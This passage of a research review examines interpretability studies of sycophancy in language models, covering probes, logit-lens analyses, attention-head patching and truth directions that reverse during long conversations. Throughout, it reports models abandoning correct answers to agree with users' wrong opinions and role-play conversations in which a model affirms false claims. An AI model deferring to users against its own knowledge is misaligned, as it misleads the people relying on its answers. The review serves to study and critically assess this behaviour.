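Editing the prediction subspace raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5% and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%. At the edited layers, this subspace was 65° to 70° away from the directions that set the logits of the answer symbols, so the edit did not work by adding to those logits directly. The accuracy gains are good evidence that the prediction subspace influences the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model had the knowledge, because writing any accurate classifier's output into that subspace should improve the answers, even if the classifier did not use the model's states.

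TruthfulQA's options give away many of the answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% on a multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Park and colleagues' knowledge probes scored 80.1% and 76.3%, but they used a version with four sampled options, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. TruthfulQA's creators acknowledge in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* that showing all the options at once allows shortcuts such as picking the odd one out. A probe trained on labelled questions could learn these cues from the model's internal states, which represent the text of every option.

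### Probes against the visible text

The same objection applies to answers that models write themselves. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write a conclusion instead of checking one, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.818 in the 4B model). Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to recognise without access to the model. Grading answers by keywords made the problem worse because the grades depended partly on wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting the wording.

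Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a classifier that already has the prompt, the answer's text and the output scores. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. For open-ended answers, hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004, but there was little room for improvement because the identifier in the answer was enough for an AUROC of 0.98 in Qwen2.5-7B. For multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.039 in Llama-3.1-8B, even when the baseline included the full response. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small gain of at most three percentage points over features of the prompt.

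Hidden states can be more useful before a response has stated its answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from partway through such responses raised the AUROC by 0.243 over a baseline of 0.515. The baseline used only the average and lowest log-probability of the tokens so far, and in comparisons across questions the hidden states did not beat every method that reads the text.

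*Masked by Consensus* (2026) replaced the text baseline with a second language model. Probes on the second model's states predicted the correctness of the first model's answers about as well as probes on the first model's own states did. The first model's own states gave an advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions where the models disagreed. Much of what correctness probes detect may therefore be how difficult a question is for language models in general, which is weak evidence about whether a particular model reached the right answer and then failed to give it.

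## When a user states a wrong opinion, is the model's own judgement overridden or never formed?

When a model gives up a correct answer after the user names a wrong one, researchers call it *sycophancy*. The model may have worked out the right answer and then lost it, as GPT-J sometimes does with false demonstrations. Or the user's opinion may have interfered earlier, so that the model never settled on the right answer in that run. Many researchers describe sycophancy as an override, but not all of their measurements support that description.

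### An answer that never takes the lead

Wang and colleagues tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions covering 57 subjects. Before each question, they added a user's opinion that named one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that a model gets wrong even without an opinion, so they overstate how often the opinion displaced a correct answer.

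To see when the preference changes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and rescaled the logits of the four options:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit).

The leading option scores 1 and the last option scores 0. In the first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stands out. Their scores separate between layers 16 and 19, where the correct answer rises on neutral prompts and the user's answer rises on prompts that state an opinion. On those opinion prompts, the correct answer never gains a strong lead.

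This result fits poorly with the idea that the model forms its own judgement and the user's opinion then overrides it, because the correct answer should then lead in some layers. Wang and colleagues write that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from emerging, although their title and conclusion describe an override. The opinion could still override a judgement that the lens can't detect. The curves are also averages, so they could stay flat if the correct answer led only briefly and at different layers for different questions.

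The researchers describe a second stage, in which the model's representations diverge after its preference has shifted. Their evidence is that the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the lens's outputs on neutral and opinion prompts stays near zero until late in the network and rises after the scores have separated. But both measures come from the same lens, and the score ignores the overall size of the logits. The leading option scores 1 whether the logits are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 or 10, 0, 0 and 0, while the KL divergence stays small until the probabilities become lopsided. A single process in which the logits grow with depth could therefore produce the delay between the two changes.

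### Patching at the last layer

The causal test swapped internal states between neutral and opinion runs at the layer where the two diverge most. Copying the neutral state into the opinion run lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. But the test used layer 32, the last layer, where a swap would change the answers regardless of where the bias began. The paper also places the peak divergence around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another. A swap at layer 23 would have been more informative, but that layer still comes after the split.

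The choice of layer also weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models don't encode the user's expertise. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model, and the states for the different levels of expertise nearly coincided at layer 32, the last layer. But if expertise has little effect on the answer, the states at the last layer would be similar even if earlier layers encoded expertise.

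Expertise had a large effect when the expert was someone other than the user. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) compared 13 kinds of social pressure on 56 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Models abandoned the right answer in 55% of cases when the prompt cited an expert who endorsed the wrong one, and in 17% to 47% when the user stated the wrong answer as their own belief, depending on how sure the user sounded.

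On one account, a model changes its answer when the user's opinion lowers the margin between the right and wrong answers by more than that margin's value on the neutral prompt. This account doesn't require a separate step that overrides the model's own judgement. Larger instruction-tuned models had larger neutral margins, and the same pressure shifted those margins less. Larger base models also had larger neutral margins, but they were slightly more sensitive to pressure.

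Some of the shift may be reasonable, since a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model's odds are 8 to 1 for the right answer over the user's answer, and users are three times as likely to name an option when it is correct as when it is wrong. The odds should then fall to 8 to 3, which still favours the right answer. *BASIL* (2025) measures how far models depart from such Bayesian updating. Neither this comparison nor the threshold account shows where in the network the shift begins.

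### The opinion arrives before the answer

To find that location, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of changing a model's answer from D to B. In the first, the model switches from the correct answer to a wrong one because of a user's opinion. In the second, the user gives no opinion, but the researchers swap the letters of the two options, so the model is still correct when it answers B.

They then copied the neutral run's state at the last token into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. In the run with swapped letters, the copied state had almost no effect before layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the answer evidently had not reached the last token by then. In the run with the opinion, the effect began around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before there is an answer there to override.

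The researchers traced the two signals to different attention heads. *Opinion heads*, in the layers before layer 17, influence the answer only when the prompt contains an opinion. A linear classifier can decode the user's option from these heads' output but decodes the correct option poorly. *Answer retrieval heads*, from layer 17 onwards, influence the answer in both comparisons and carry whichever answer the model is about to give.

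The test used only questions on which the user's opinion had changed the model's answer, so agreement with the user started at 100%. Replacing the output of just four opinion heads at the last token with their neutral output cut agreement to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it, replacing ten heads cut it to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

This is also evidence that the misled run contains some correct judgement. The intervention changed only the output of a few heads at one position, and the opinion still affected the rest of the run, so that run must have kept most of what the model needed to avoid the user's answer. In Llama, zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy on prompts with a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered it on neutral prompts by at most 6. The correct answer apparently never forms at the last token, but the information needed to reach it is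 still available elsewhere in the network.

The opinion heads seem to pass on a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. Copying their output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the output of answer retrieval heads did. The opinion heads also don't depend on matching words. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it, eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same.

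Most of these heads are already influential in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned version, the ten strongest opinion heads have more than twice the effect they have in the base model, while the strongest answer retrieval heads have nearly the same effect in both. Post-training apparently made the model more responsive to opinions without changing how it retrieves answers.

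Pressure that names no answer works differently. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others carried the correct answer after the challenge, and Chen and colleagues infer from this, and from the effect of patching these heads, that they suppress it. This is closer to a true override, because the model had already given the correct answer. The challenge reversed 38.6% of known answers in Llama, 10.7% in Mistral and 0.8% in Gemma.

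### Heads that respond to false statements

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the strongest case for an override, with experiments on twelve open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one kind of prompt, a user states a belief about a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model must label a statement true or false. For each kind, Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their average output at the last token differed between right and wrong claims.

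In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both lists, and across the twelve models the shared proportion ranged from 40% to 87%. Zeroing Gemma's 13 shared heads raised its agreement with wrong beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that something is wrong and control deference rather than knowledge.

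If the model can still judge facts without the heads that supposedly register the error, it is unclear what "registering the error" means. Other components may also detect false statements and be enough for the true-or-false task. The shared heads would then only carry a copy of that judgement to the part of the network that responds to the user.

The heads may instead carry a tendency to reject what the prompt proposes. The right response to a wrong claim is "no" or "false" in both kinds of prompt, so a head that contributes to a rejection would rank highly in both lists. When Pandey passed the shared direction through Gemma's unembedding matrix, it promoted words such as "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other. Sparse autoencoder results from Llama-3.1-8B gave mixed support for this explanation. Of the 100 strongest features for wrong user beliefs, 41 were also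 among the strongest for false statements and 24 among the strongest for the sentiment of film reviews. Part of the signal therefore seems to concern evaluation in general.

Accuracy can stay stable even if the model becomes less likely to reject statements. Suppose Gemma initially got 60% of the true statements and 78% of the false ones right, for an average of 69%. If it then said "true" more often and got 79% of the true statements and 61% of the false ones right, the average would be 70%. Pandey's figures would be stronger evidence if they included the two accuracies separately, or the AUROC of the margin.

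The unchanged accuracy in Qwen3-8B is even weaker evidence, because it was 50% before and after zeroing, which may be chance. A model that gives every statement the same answer would score 50%, as Qwen3-0.6B did on logic problems when it always answered "YES". Qwen2.5-32B is more informative because its accuracy stayed well above chance, at 68.5% before and 67.5% after. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B also lowered its agreement rate from 100% to 39%. The heads can't have the same role in two models if zeroing them makes one agree more and the other agree less.

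The ranking also averages over prompts, comparing all those that contain a wrong belief with all those that contain a right one. At a 28% agreement rate, Gemma rejected most of the wrong beliefs, so the signal could come mainly from the prompts where it did so. Showing that the model registers an error and agrees anyway would require finding the signal in the prompts where it agreed.

Qwen3-8B comes closest to showing a judgement that is formed and then overridden. It agreed with every wrong belief on the held-out test, yet a probe fitted to distinguish right from wrong user beliefs also separated true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. The internal states therefore seem to contain a distinction that the answers don't show. But a model that always agrees may lean towards "yes" in general (a threshold offset) rather than defer to users specifically.

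This result is compatible with Ying and colleagues' finding that ordinary truth probes barely detect sycophantic answers. They labelled whether the model gave up its original answer, while Pandey labelled whether the user's claim was wrong. A model could represent the user's error even if a truth probe detects little in the model's own reply.

### Better training and larger models

Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. Agreement with wrong beliefs dropped from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey removed the *sycophancy direction* (the average difference between internal states on prompts with wrong and right beliefs), agreement rose by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. Pandey interprets this to mean that the new training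 hid the mechanism without removing it.

The totals suggest a more modest conclusion. With the direction removed, agreement was 49.5% in Llama-3.1 and 30.5% in Llama-3.3. The newer model without the direction still agreed less often than the older model with it, so the training must have changed something else as well. In a more controlled experiment, Pandey trained two small models to correct users' errors. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC of probes for wrong beliefs, tested on detecting false statements, changed by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that training can make a model less deferential without much changing how it internally distinguishes right claims from wrong ones.

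In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of all 57 shared heads with their averages had no detectable effect on agreement. Pandey attributes this to other components carrying the same information. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for directions associated with several kinds of sycophancy. Adding them to neutral states reproduced most of the change in behaviour, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%. A direction can therefore be enough to cause agreement without being necessary for it.

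Pandey's main evidence on the timing of the override comes from applying the logit lens to three models. At each layer, the analysis takes the average log-odds on prompts where the model went on to disagree with a wrong belief and subtracts the average on prompts where it went on to agree. The *mid-layer excess* is

(largest difference − final difference) / final difference.

| Model | Largest difference | Layer of largest difference | Final difference | Mid-layer excess |
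|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 | 19 of 26 | 8.9 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 30 of 32 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 80 of 80 | 1.9 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peak in the smaller models as a sign that later layers override a correct answer, and its absence in the 70B model as a sign that the override is spread over many layers. But the measure compares two groups of prompts and doesn't show whether the correct answer ever led on the prompts where the model ended up agreeing with the user.

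If the log-odds measure how far the model leans towards disagreeing, an override predicts the opposite pattern. Both groups should lean towards disagreement in the middle layers, so the difference between them should be small there and grow only when later layers push one group towards agreement. A large difference at layer 19 of Gemma would mean the two groups had already separated by then. The steady rise in Llama fits a late push better, although a judgement that forms late would look the same.

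The excess shrinks from 127% to 0%, but this is weak evidence that overrides become less common in larger models. The three models come from different families, so they differ in more than size, and log-odds from different layers aren't on a common scale.

### One matrix or a few heads

Sycophancy may depend on a very small part of the weights. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, studied eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components ordered by strength,

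W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where s₁ is the largest of the strengths. In ten of the models, weakening the dominant part of a single feed-forward matrix reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening it raised sycophancy on otherwise neutral inputs by 18 points.

These effects are large, but they don't show whether the model had formed a correct judgement before the edited layer. Changing a matrix alters that layer's output at every token, including those of the opinion, so the edit could affect how the model processes the opinion, how much weight the opinion gets, or how readily the model agrees with anything. The increase on neutral inputs makes the last possibility worth testing. Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that strong versions of the edit also affect other abilities, although in Gemma-4-E2B-it the edit reduced sycophancy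 and improved reasoning.

The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the edit failed because the tendency to comply was spread over many components of the weights. But Chen and colleagues removed most of the agreement in the instruction-tuned version of that model by patching ten attention heads. A behaviour can therefore be spread out in one part of a network and fairly concentrated in another, so whether it is localised is a poor guide to when the error arises.

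Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that attention heads were better targets than feed-forward layers. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Probes could tell reversals from cases where the model kept its correct answer, with up to 99.6% accuracy in Gemma's residual stream. The team then shifted internal states away from the directions that the probes had found:

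| Intervention | Correct answers reversed, Gemma | Correct answers reversed, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |

In Llama, a random direction produced about a third as large a reduction as the probe direction, so part of the benefit may come from any disturbance to the heads. In Gemma, accuracy after the challenge rose from 42.6% to 53.6%. The other figures imply that more than half of this gain came from questions Gemma had first answered wrongly, so steering did more than make it keep its first answer.

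The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's own concession, such as "You are absolutely right". Those words become input for later tokens, so a probe that reads states after the concession may detect the concession itself. This would help explain why probe accuracy was already high in early layers. The probe would then detect that the model has begun to give in, but not why.

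Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with one that earlier research linked to truthful answers. Across the heads, the two had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Steering along the truthful direction made both the first and the second answer more accurate but hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it. Knowing the answer and keeping it under pressure therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, as Pandey also argues. Pandey attributes the low overlap in their data to differences in prompt format.

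### Agreement that builds up in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a user's opinion can affect the answer through text the model itself writes. Duszenko (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic Anchors*, using four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user talks about their uncertainty or a personal connection to the topic, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts without pressure.

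Duszenko measured a sentence's influence by having the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counts as a *sycophantic anchor* if including it lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points.

In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The user suggests tidal waves and sedimentation, but the correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. Duszenko added "the answer is" after each sentence of the reasoning and measured the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer. The log ratio was +5.4 before the fifth sentence, which mentioned the village's destruction and leaned towards the user's answer, and −2.4 after it. With natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour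 of the correct answer to 11 to 1 against it.

The model would have answered correctly if it had stopped one sentence earlier, so in this case it formed a correct judgement and then lost it. The change happened between sentences rather than between layers. Every later token takes the written argument for the wrong answer as input, so the model could reach that answer without any late layer overriding a correct one. An analysis of only the final token might show a consistent preference for the wrong answer without showing how it arose.

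However, an anchor doesn't necessarily determine the final answer. Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses from the Llama-based model, an average of nearly three per response. The share of correct answers can't fall by 50 percentage points more than twice unless it recovers in between, so the model must often have moved back towards the correct answer after an anchor.

At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, a linear probe for sycophantic anchors was 55% to 68% accurate, depending on the model. At the anchor itself, it was 73% to 78% accurate. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during generation and isn't determined by the prompt. The increase in accuracy is evidence of a buildup, but it doesn't rule out an earlier effect of the prompt. Every prompt contained a wrong suggestion, and a probe that compares outcomes can't detect a bias common to all of them.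 The suggestion may already have shifted the model's internal state by the end of every prompt, and the written reasoning may then have determined which answers went wrong.

The internal signal also differed between models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes identified anchors with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a classifier based on word frequencies. In Falcon-H1R-7B, which combines a transformer with another type of network, the word-based classifier reached 75.9% and the probes 67.2%. For that model, the written reasoning was a better indicator of agreement than the internal states that Duszenko examined.

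### What would decide between the two readings

A decisive test would need a truth probe that can't succeed by detecting the user's choice or the answer the model is about to give. Its training prompts should include right opinions, wrong opinions that the model rejects and wrong opinions that it accepts, so that the correct option, the user's option and the model's answer vary separately. Researchers could then apply the probe to new questions where the model accepted the user's wrong opinion, tracking the probe's output across the layers for each question instead of averaging over all prompts.

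The prompt should state the user's opinion before the question. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so an opinion placed after the options cannot change the hidden states at the options' tokens. A probe on those states would find the correct option as easily as on a neutral prompt, which would show only that the model had assessed the options before it received the opinion. If the probe also found the correct option when the opinion came first, that would mean the model had assessed the options correctly despite the opinion.

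Patching could test whether the model can use that assessment. Researchers would copy the states at the options' tokens from the misled run into a neutral run of the same question. If the model still chose the correct answer, the opinion had left the assessment usable and must have acted on a later step, such as retrieval. If the model chose the user's option instead, the opinion had changed the states at the options, either by altering the assessment of truth or by marking one option as the user's choice. A truth probe that works on both kinds of run could help separate these explanations.

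If the user's opinion overrides the model's judgement at the last token, then on individual questions the correct answer would lead at some layer and fall behind at a later one. If the correct answer never leads, but the model can retrieve it once researchers remove the earlier opinion signal, the opinion prevented the answer from forming at that token. For reasoning models, researchers would need to repeat the test after each sentence, because the correct answer can form early in the reasoning and change before the end.

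## Do the internal representations of truth change with the prompt?

A truth probe fitted on neutral prompts can reveal what a misled model represents as true only if the probe's direction has the same meaning under misleading prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* by following such a direction through whole conversations. They found that it can reverse, so that the probe classifies wrong answers as factual and right answers as false.

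### A direction that reverses

Most experiments used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. The researchers wrote two kinds of yes-no question. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, should have the same answer in any conversation. Topic questions concern the subject of one conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experience). The researchers gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded its internal state at the answer token. A logistic regression fitted to generic questions then gave each answer a score, φ(q, a), for how factual it appeared.

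They summarised the scores for a set of questions as a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, the question contributes 5. A conversation that lowered both scores by 4 would leave the contribution at 5. A general leaning towards "Yes" would also cancel out, because "Yes" is the factual answer to half the questions. A negative margin therefore can't come from a threshold offset. It means that the non-factual answers now score higher overall.

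In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers. Two reversed examples followed. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative over the next two turns. A direction for ethical judgements, found in the same way, also reversed. Both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

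The researchers suspected that the direction tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, since the two coincide on neutral prompts. They therefore refitted the regression on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the true answer as factual. The new direction had to pick out the true answer even when the false one was appropriate.

They then replayed two written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

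| Questions | Accuracy when asked alone | Accuracy after the conversation | Margin after the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% in both cases | Roughly preserved |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

Even the truth direction built to withstand the opposite-day prompt reversed on questions about the conversation topics. This result is easier to interpret for the chakra conversation than for the one about machine consciousness, because philosophers dispute the factual answers to some questions about machine consciousness.

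Lampinen and colleagues could reliably decode factuality starting at around layers 24 to 26, which they put at about a third of the way through the network. The topic questions were already reversed at that depth and mostly stayed reversed in later layers, which doesn't fit a late override. Attention at any layer can bring in only what the preceding layers computed at earlier tokens, so computation near the output while the model processed the conversation could not have caused a reversal at layer 26. However, the regression could not decode factuality in the earliest layers, so a correct judgement might exist there in some other form.

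### Conversations, stories and roles

The reversal occurred whether or not the model wrote its own side of the conversation. When the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma reply, they found much the same change. In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

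Stories moved the margin much less than the conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that civilisation hardly moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious, in which a character shared the tested model's name, had somewhat more effect. False content in the prompt is therefore not enough to explain the reversal. It seems to matter whether the model has been speaking as someone who holds the false view.

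The researchers also added a turn to the chakra conversation. The user revealed that the conversation was an evaluation and asked for a critique, and the model listed its own errors in a scripted reply. The topic margin moved most of the way back but did not become positive. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly fell in the same turn, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a lower margin doesn't always go with worse answers.

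The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version changed little. The reversals grew with model size, even though larger instruction-tuned models resist user pressure better. The 4B model may process long conversations less well, so its stable margin isn't necessarily a sign of firmer knowledge.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the results as role play, in which the model's representations reorganise to fit the part it is playing but its underlying knowledge need not have changed. The quick swings during the argument support this, since it would be odd for a model to lose and regain knowledge at every change of speaker.

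The reversal is limited evidence about errors in answers, because the researchers read the states after the answer token and so could not test whether those states help to produce the answer. A state at the word "Yes" might encode how well "Yes" fits what the speaker has said so far. Asking the question could also change the role the model plays. The study covers few conversations and doesn't identify the mechanism.

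A separate experiment intervened before the answer, using a direction that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" when a question stood alone, but less likely to say "Yes" to the chakra questions after the chakra conversation. In the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely. The experiment shows that an intervention tested on short prompts can have the opposite effect in a long conversation. It doesn't show that the reversed factuality direction controls answers, because it involved different internal states from the ones used to calculate the margins.

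Contrast-consistent search, which finds truth directions without labels, was even less stable. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of the generic questions correctly when the questions were asked alone. After a conversation, many of those runs fell below chance on generic questions too.

### Context that should make no difference

A prompt can legitimately shift a probe's score. If it says that four children are playing in water, a model should become more confident that the children are wet. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) separated such updates from responses to irrelevant text. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B, one instruction-tuned.

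Each test paired a hypothesis with a premise that supported or contradicted it. The researchers measured how much the premise changed the probe's probability for the hypothesis, then repeated the measurement with random characters or an unrelated statement in place of the premise. The error is the size of the second change divided by the size of the first. If the real premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and random characters change it from 0.5 to 0.65 or 0.35, the error is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5.

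In Llama-2 7B, a logistic probe fitted to school science questions without premises had an error of 1.04 when the context was random characters and 0.90 when it was unrelated statements, which means irrelevant text moved the probe's scores about as much as relevant text did. The model's output probabilities were about as sensitive to irrelevant context, with errors of 0.96 and 0.90. Fitting the probe on examples that included premises cut its errors to 0.52 and 0.58.

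These ratios overstate how misleading the irrelevant text was. They count both increases and decreases in the scores as errors, so they would be large even if random characters raised half the scores and lowered the other half. They also become large whenever the real premise has little effect. The results show that the truth scores are unstable, but not that irrelevant text systematically makes false statements look true.

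The layer-by-layer results bear more directly on where bias arises. Schouten and colleagues found that the premises already affected the probes' scores in every layer where the probes did better than chance. If the models first judged a hypothesis on its own and took the context into account only later, there should have been layers where a probe was accurate and the premises made no difference to it.

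They also compared prompts that called a premise correct with prompts that called it incorrect. This wording affected the representation of the hypothesis more in the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo than in those of the base model. Instruction tuning may make a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. A wrong opinion or false example would then more easily affect how the model represents later statements in the prompt.

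The researchers tested whether such spreading happens through the truth direction by editing Llama-2 13B's internal states for the premises. In layers 8 to 14, they moved the states at the word "correct" or "incorrect", and at the full stop after it, along the direction a probe had found. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the score of hypotheses it supported and raised the score of those it contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

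This is causal evidence that the position of one statement on the direction partly determines the position of a later one. A false sentence that the model represents as true could distort its assessment of the next sentence, which is how a representation shift would work. The experiment measured the effect on the same probe direction, not on the model's answers, so it does not show how much of the distortion reaches the output. The effect was modest, which suggests that information from the premises also reaches the hypothesis by other routes.

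### Unfamiliar wording

A prompt can weaken the truth signal without containing anything false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in ways meant to preserve their content. They added typos and stray punctuation, used the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which predictably reverses their truth value.

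A probe trained on ordinary sentences might fail on garbled ones only because they differ from its training data, so the team trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text. Poor performance then suggests that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the model's internal states, not just that the direction learned from ordinary sentences has stopped working.

For Llama 3.1 8B, three methods of telling true from false began with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple factual statements. Two were probes of the model's internal states, one linear and one nonlinear, and the third asked the model whether each statement was true. All three got worse as the model assigned the text lower probability, which the researchers used as a measure of unfamiliarity. Performance fell more steeply for the model's own answers (standardised slope −0.64) than for the linear probe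 (−0.43), so the internal states kept somewhat more of the distinction between true and false statements.

The internal signal declined about as fast on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form as it did on the full set. Larger models did not do better by this measure. Of the models compared, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline with the non-linear probe (−1.53), while Gemma-3 4B had almost none (−0.07).

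Unfamiliarity doesn't explain every case, since translation worsened the probes' performance without making the text measurably less probable. Negation neither worsened their performance nor made the text measurably less probable. Some alterations may also have damaged the content, because enough typos can make a statement unreadable and machine translation makes mistakes. The most extreme cases are therefore weak evidence that the model lost track of a fact it could still have recognised.

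Still, the results make it harder to interpret experiments that use misleading prompts, such as the absurd prefix that Burns and colleagues used. If true and false statements remain hard to separate even after refitting, the prompt's odd wording may be partly responsible, not just its false content. These experiments need to compare a misleading prompt with one that is equally unusual but accurate.

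### Measuring the change as an angle

Another approach is to measure how far the truth direction turns when context appears. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, did this in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they instructed the model either to support it or to refute it, with and without a relevant passage of text. They recorded the state at the end of each prompt and calculated

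v = a(true) − a(false),

where a(true) is the state in which the model is about to write the true response and a(false) the state in which it is about to write the false one. The angle θ between v with context and v without it measures the change in direction.

In all four models, the two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers, and the angle between them shrank in the middle layers. It then levelled off or grew again, depending on the model and the type of text. Context that contradicted what the models had learned in training produced larger angles than context that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than five kinds of random or mismatched text did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than these texts did.

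The angle has a weakness as a measure of truth, because it doesn't depend on which statements are true. Let d be the state when the model is about to support a statement minus the state when it is about to refute it. For a true statement, supporting it is the true response, so v = d. For a false statement, v = −d. The cosine of the angle is then

(±d₁ · ±d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|) = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|),

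where d₁ and d₂ are the differences with and without context. Both have the same sign for any one statement, so the signs cancel. Swapping all the labels "true" and "false" would leave every angle unchanged. The same goes for the length of the vector, which generally increased when context was present.

The angle directly measures how context changes the encoding of an instructed choice to support or refute a statement. Adarsh and colleagues also report that steering along their vectors reliably flips the models' outputs, as one would expect if the vectors encode that choice. The larger angle for contradictory passages is good evidence that the models process conflicting context differently, even into the late layers, but much weaker evidence that their representation of truth has rotated.

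A large angle between two probes can also exaggerate how differently they behave. The model's states have thousands of dimensions but barely vary along most of them, so two probes can point in quite different directions and still rank statements alike. Ying and colleagues compared probes by ordinary cosine similarity and by a version that gives more weight to directions along which the states vary. The weighted version explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe fitted to one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary version.

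### Two labels for one probe

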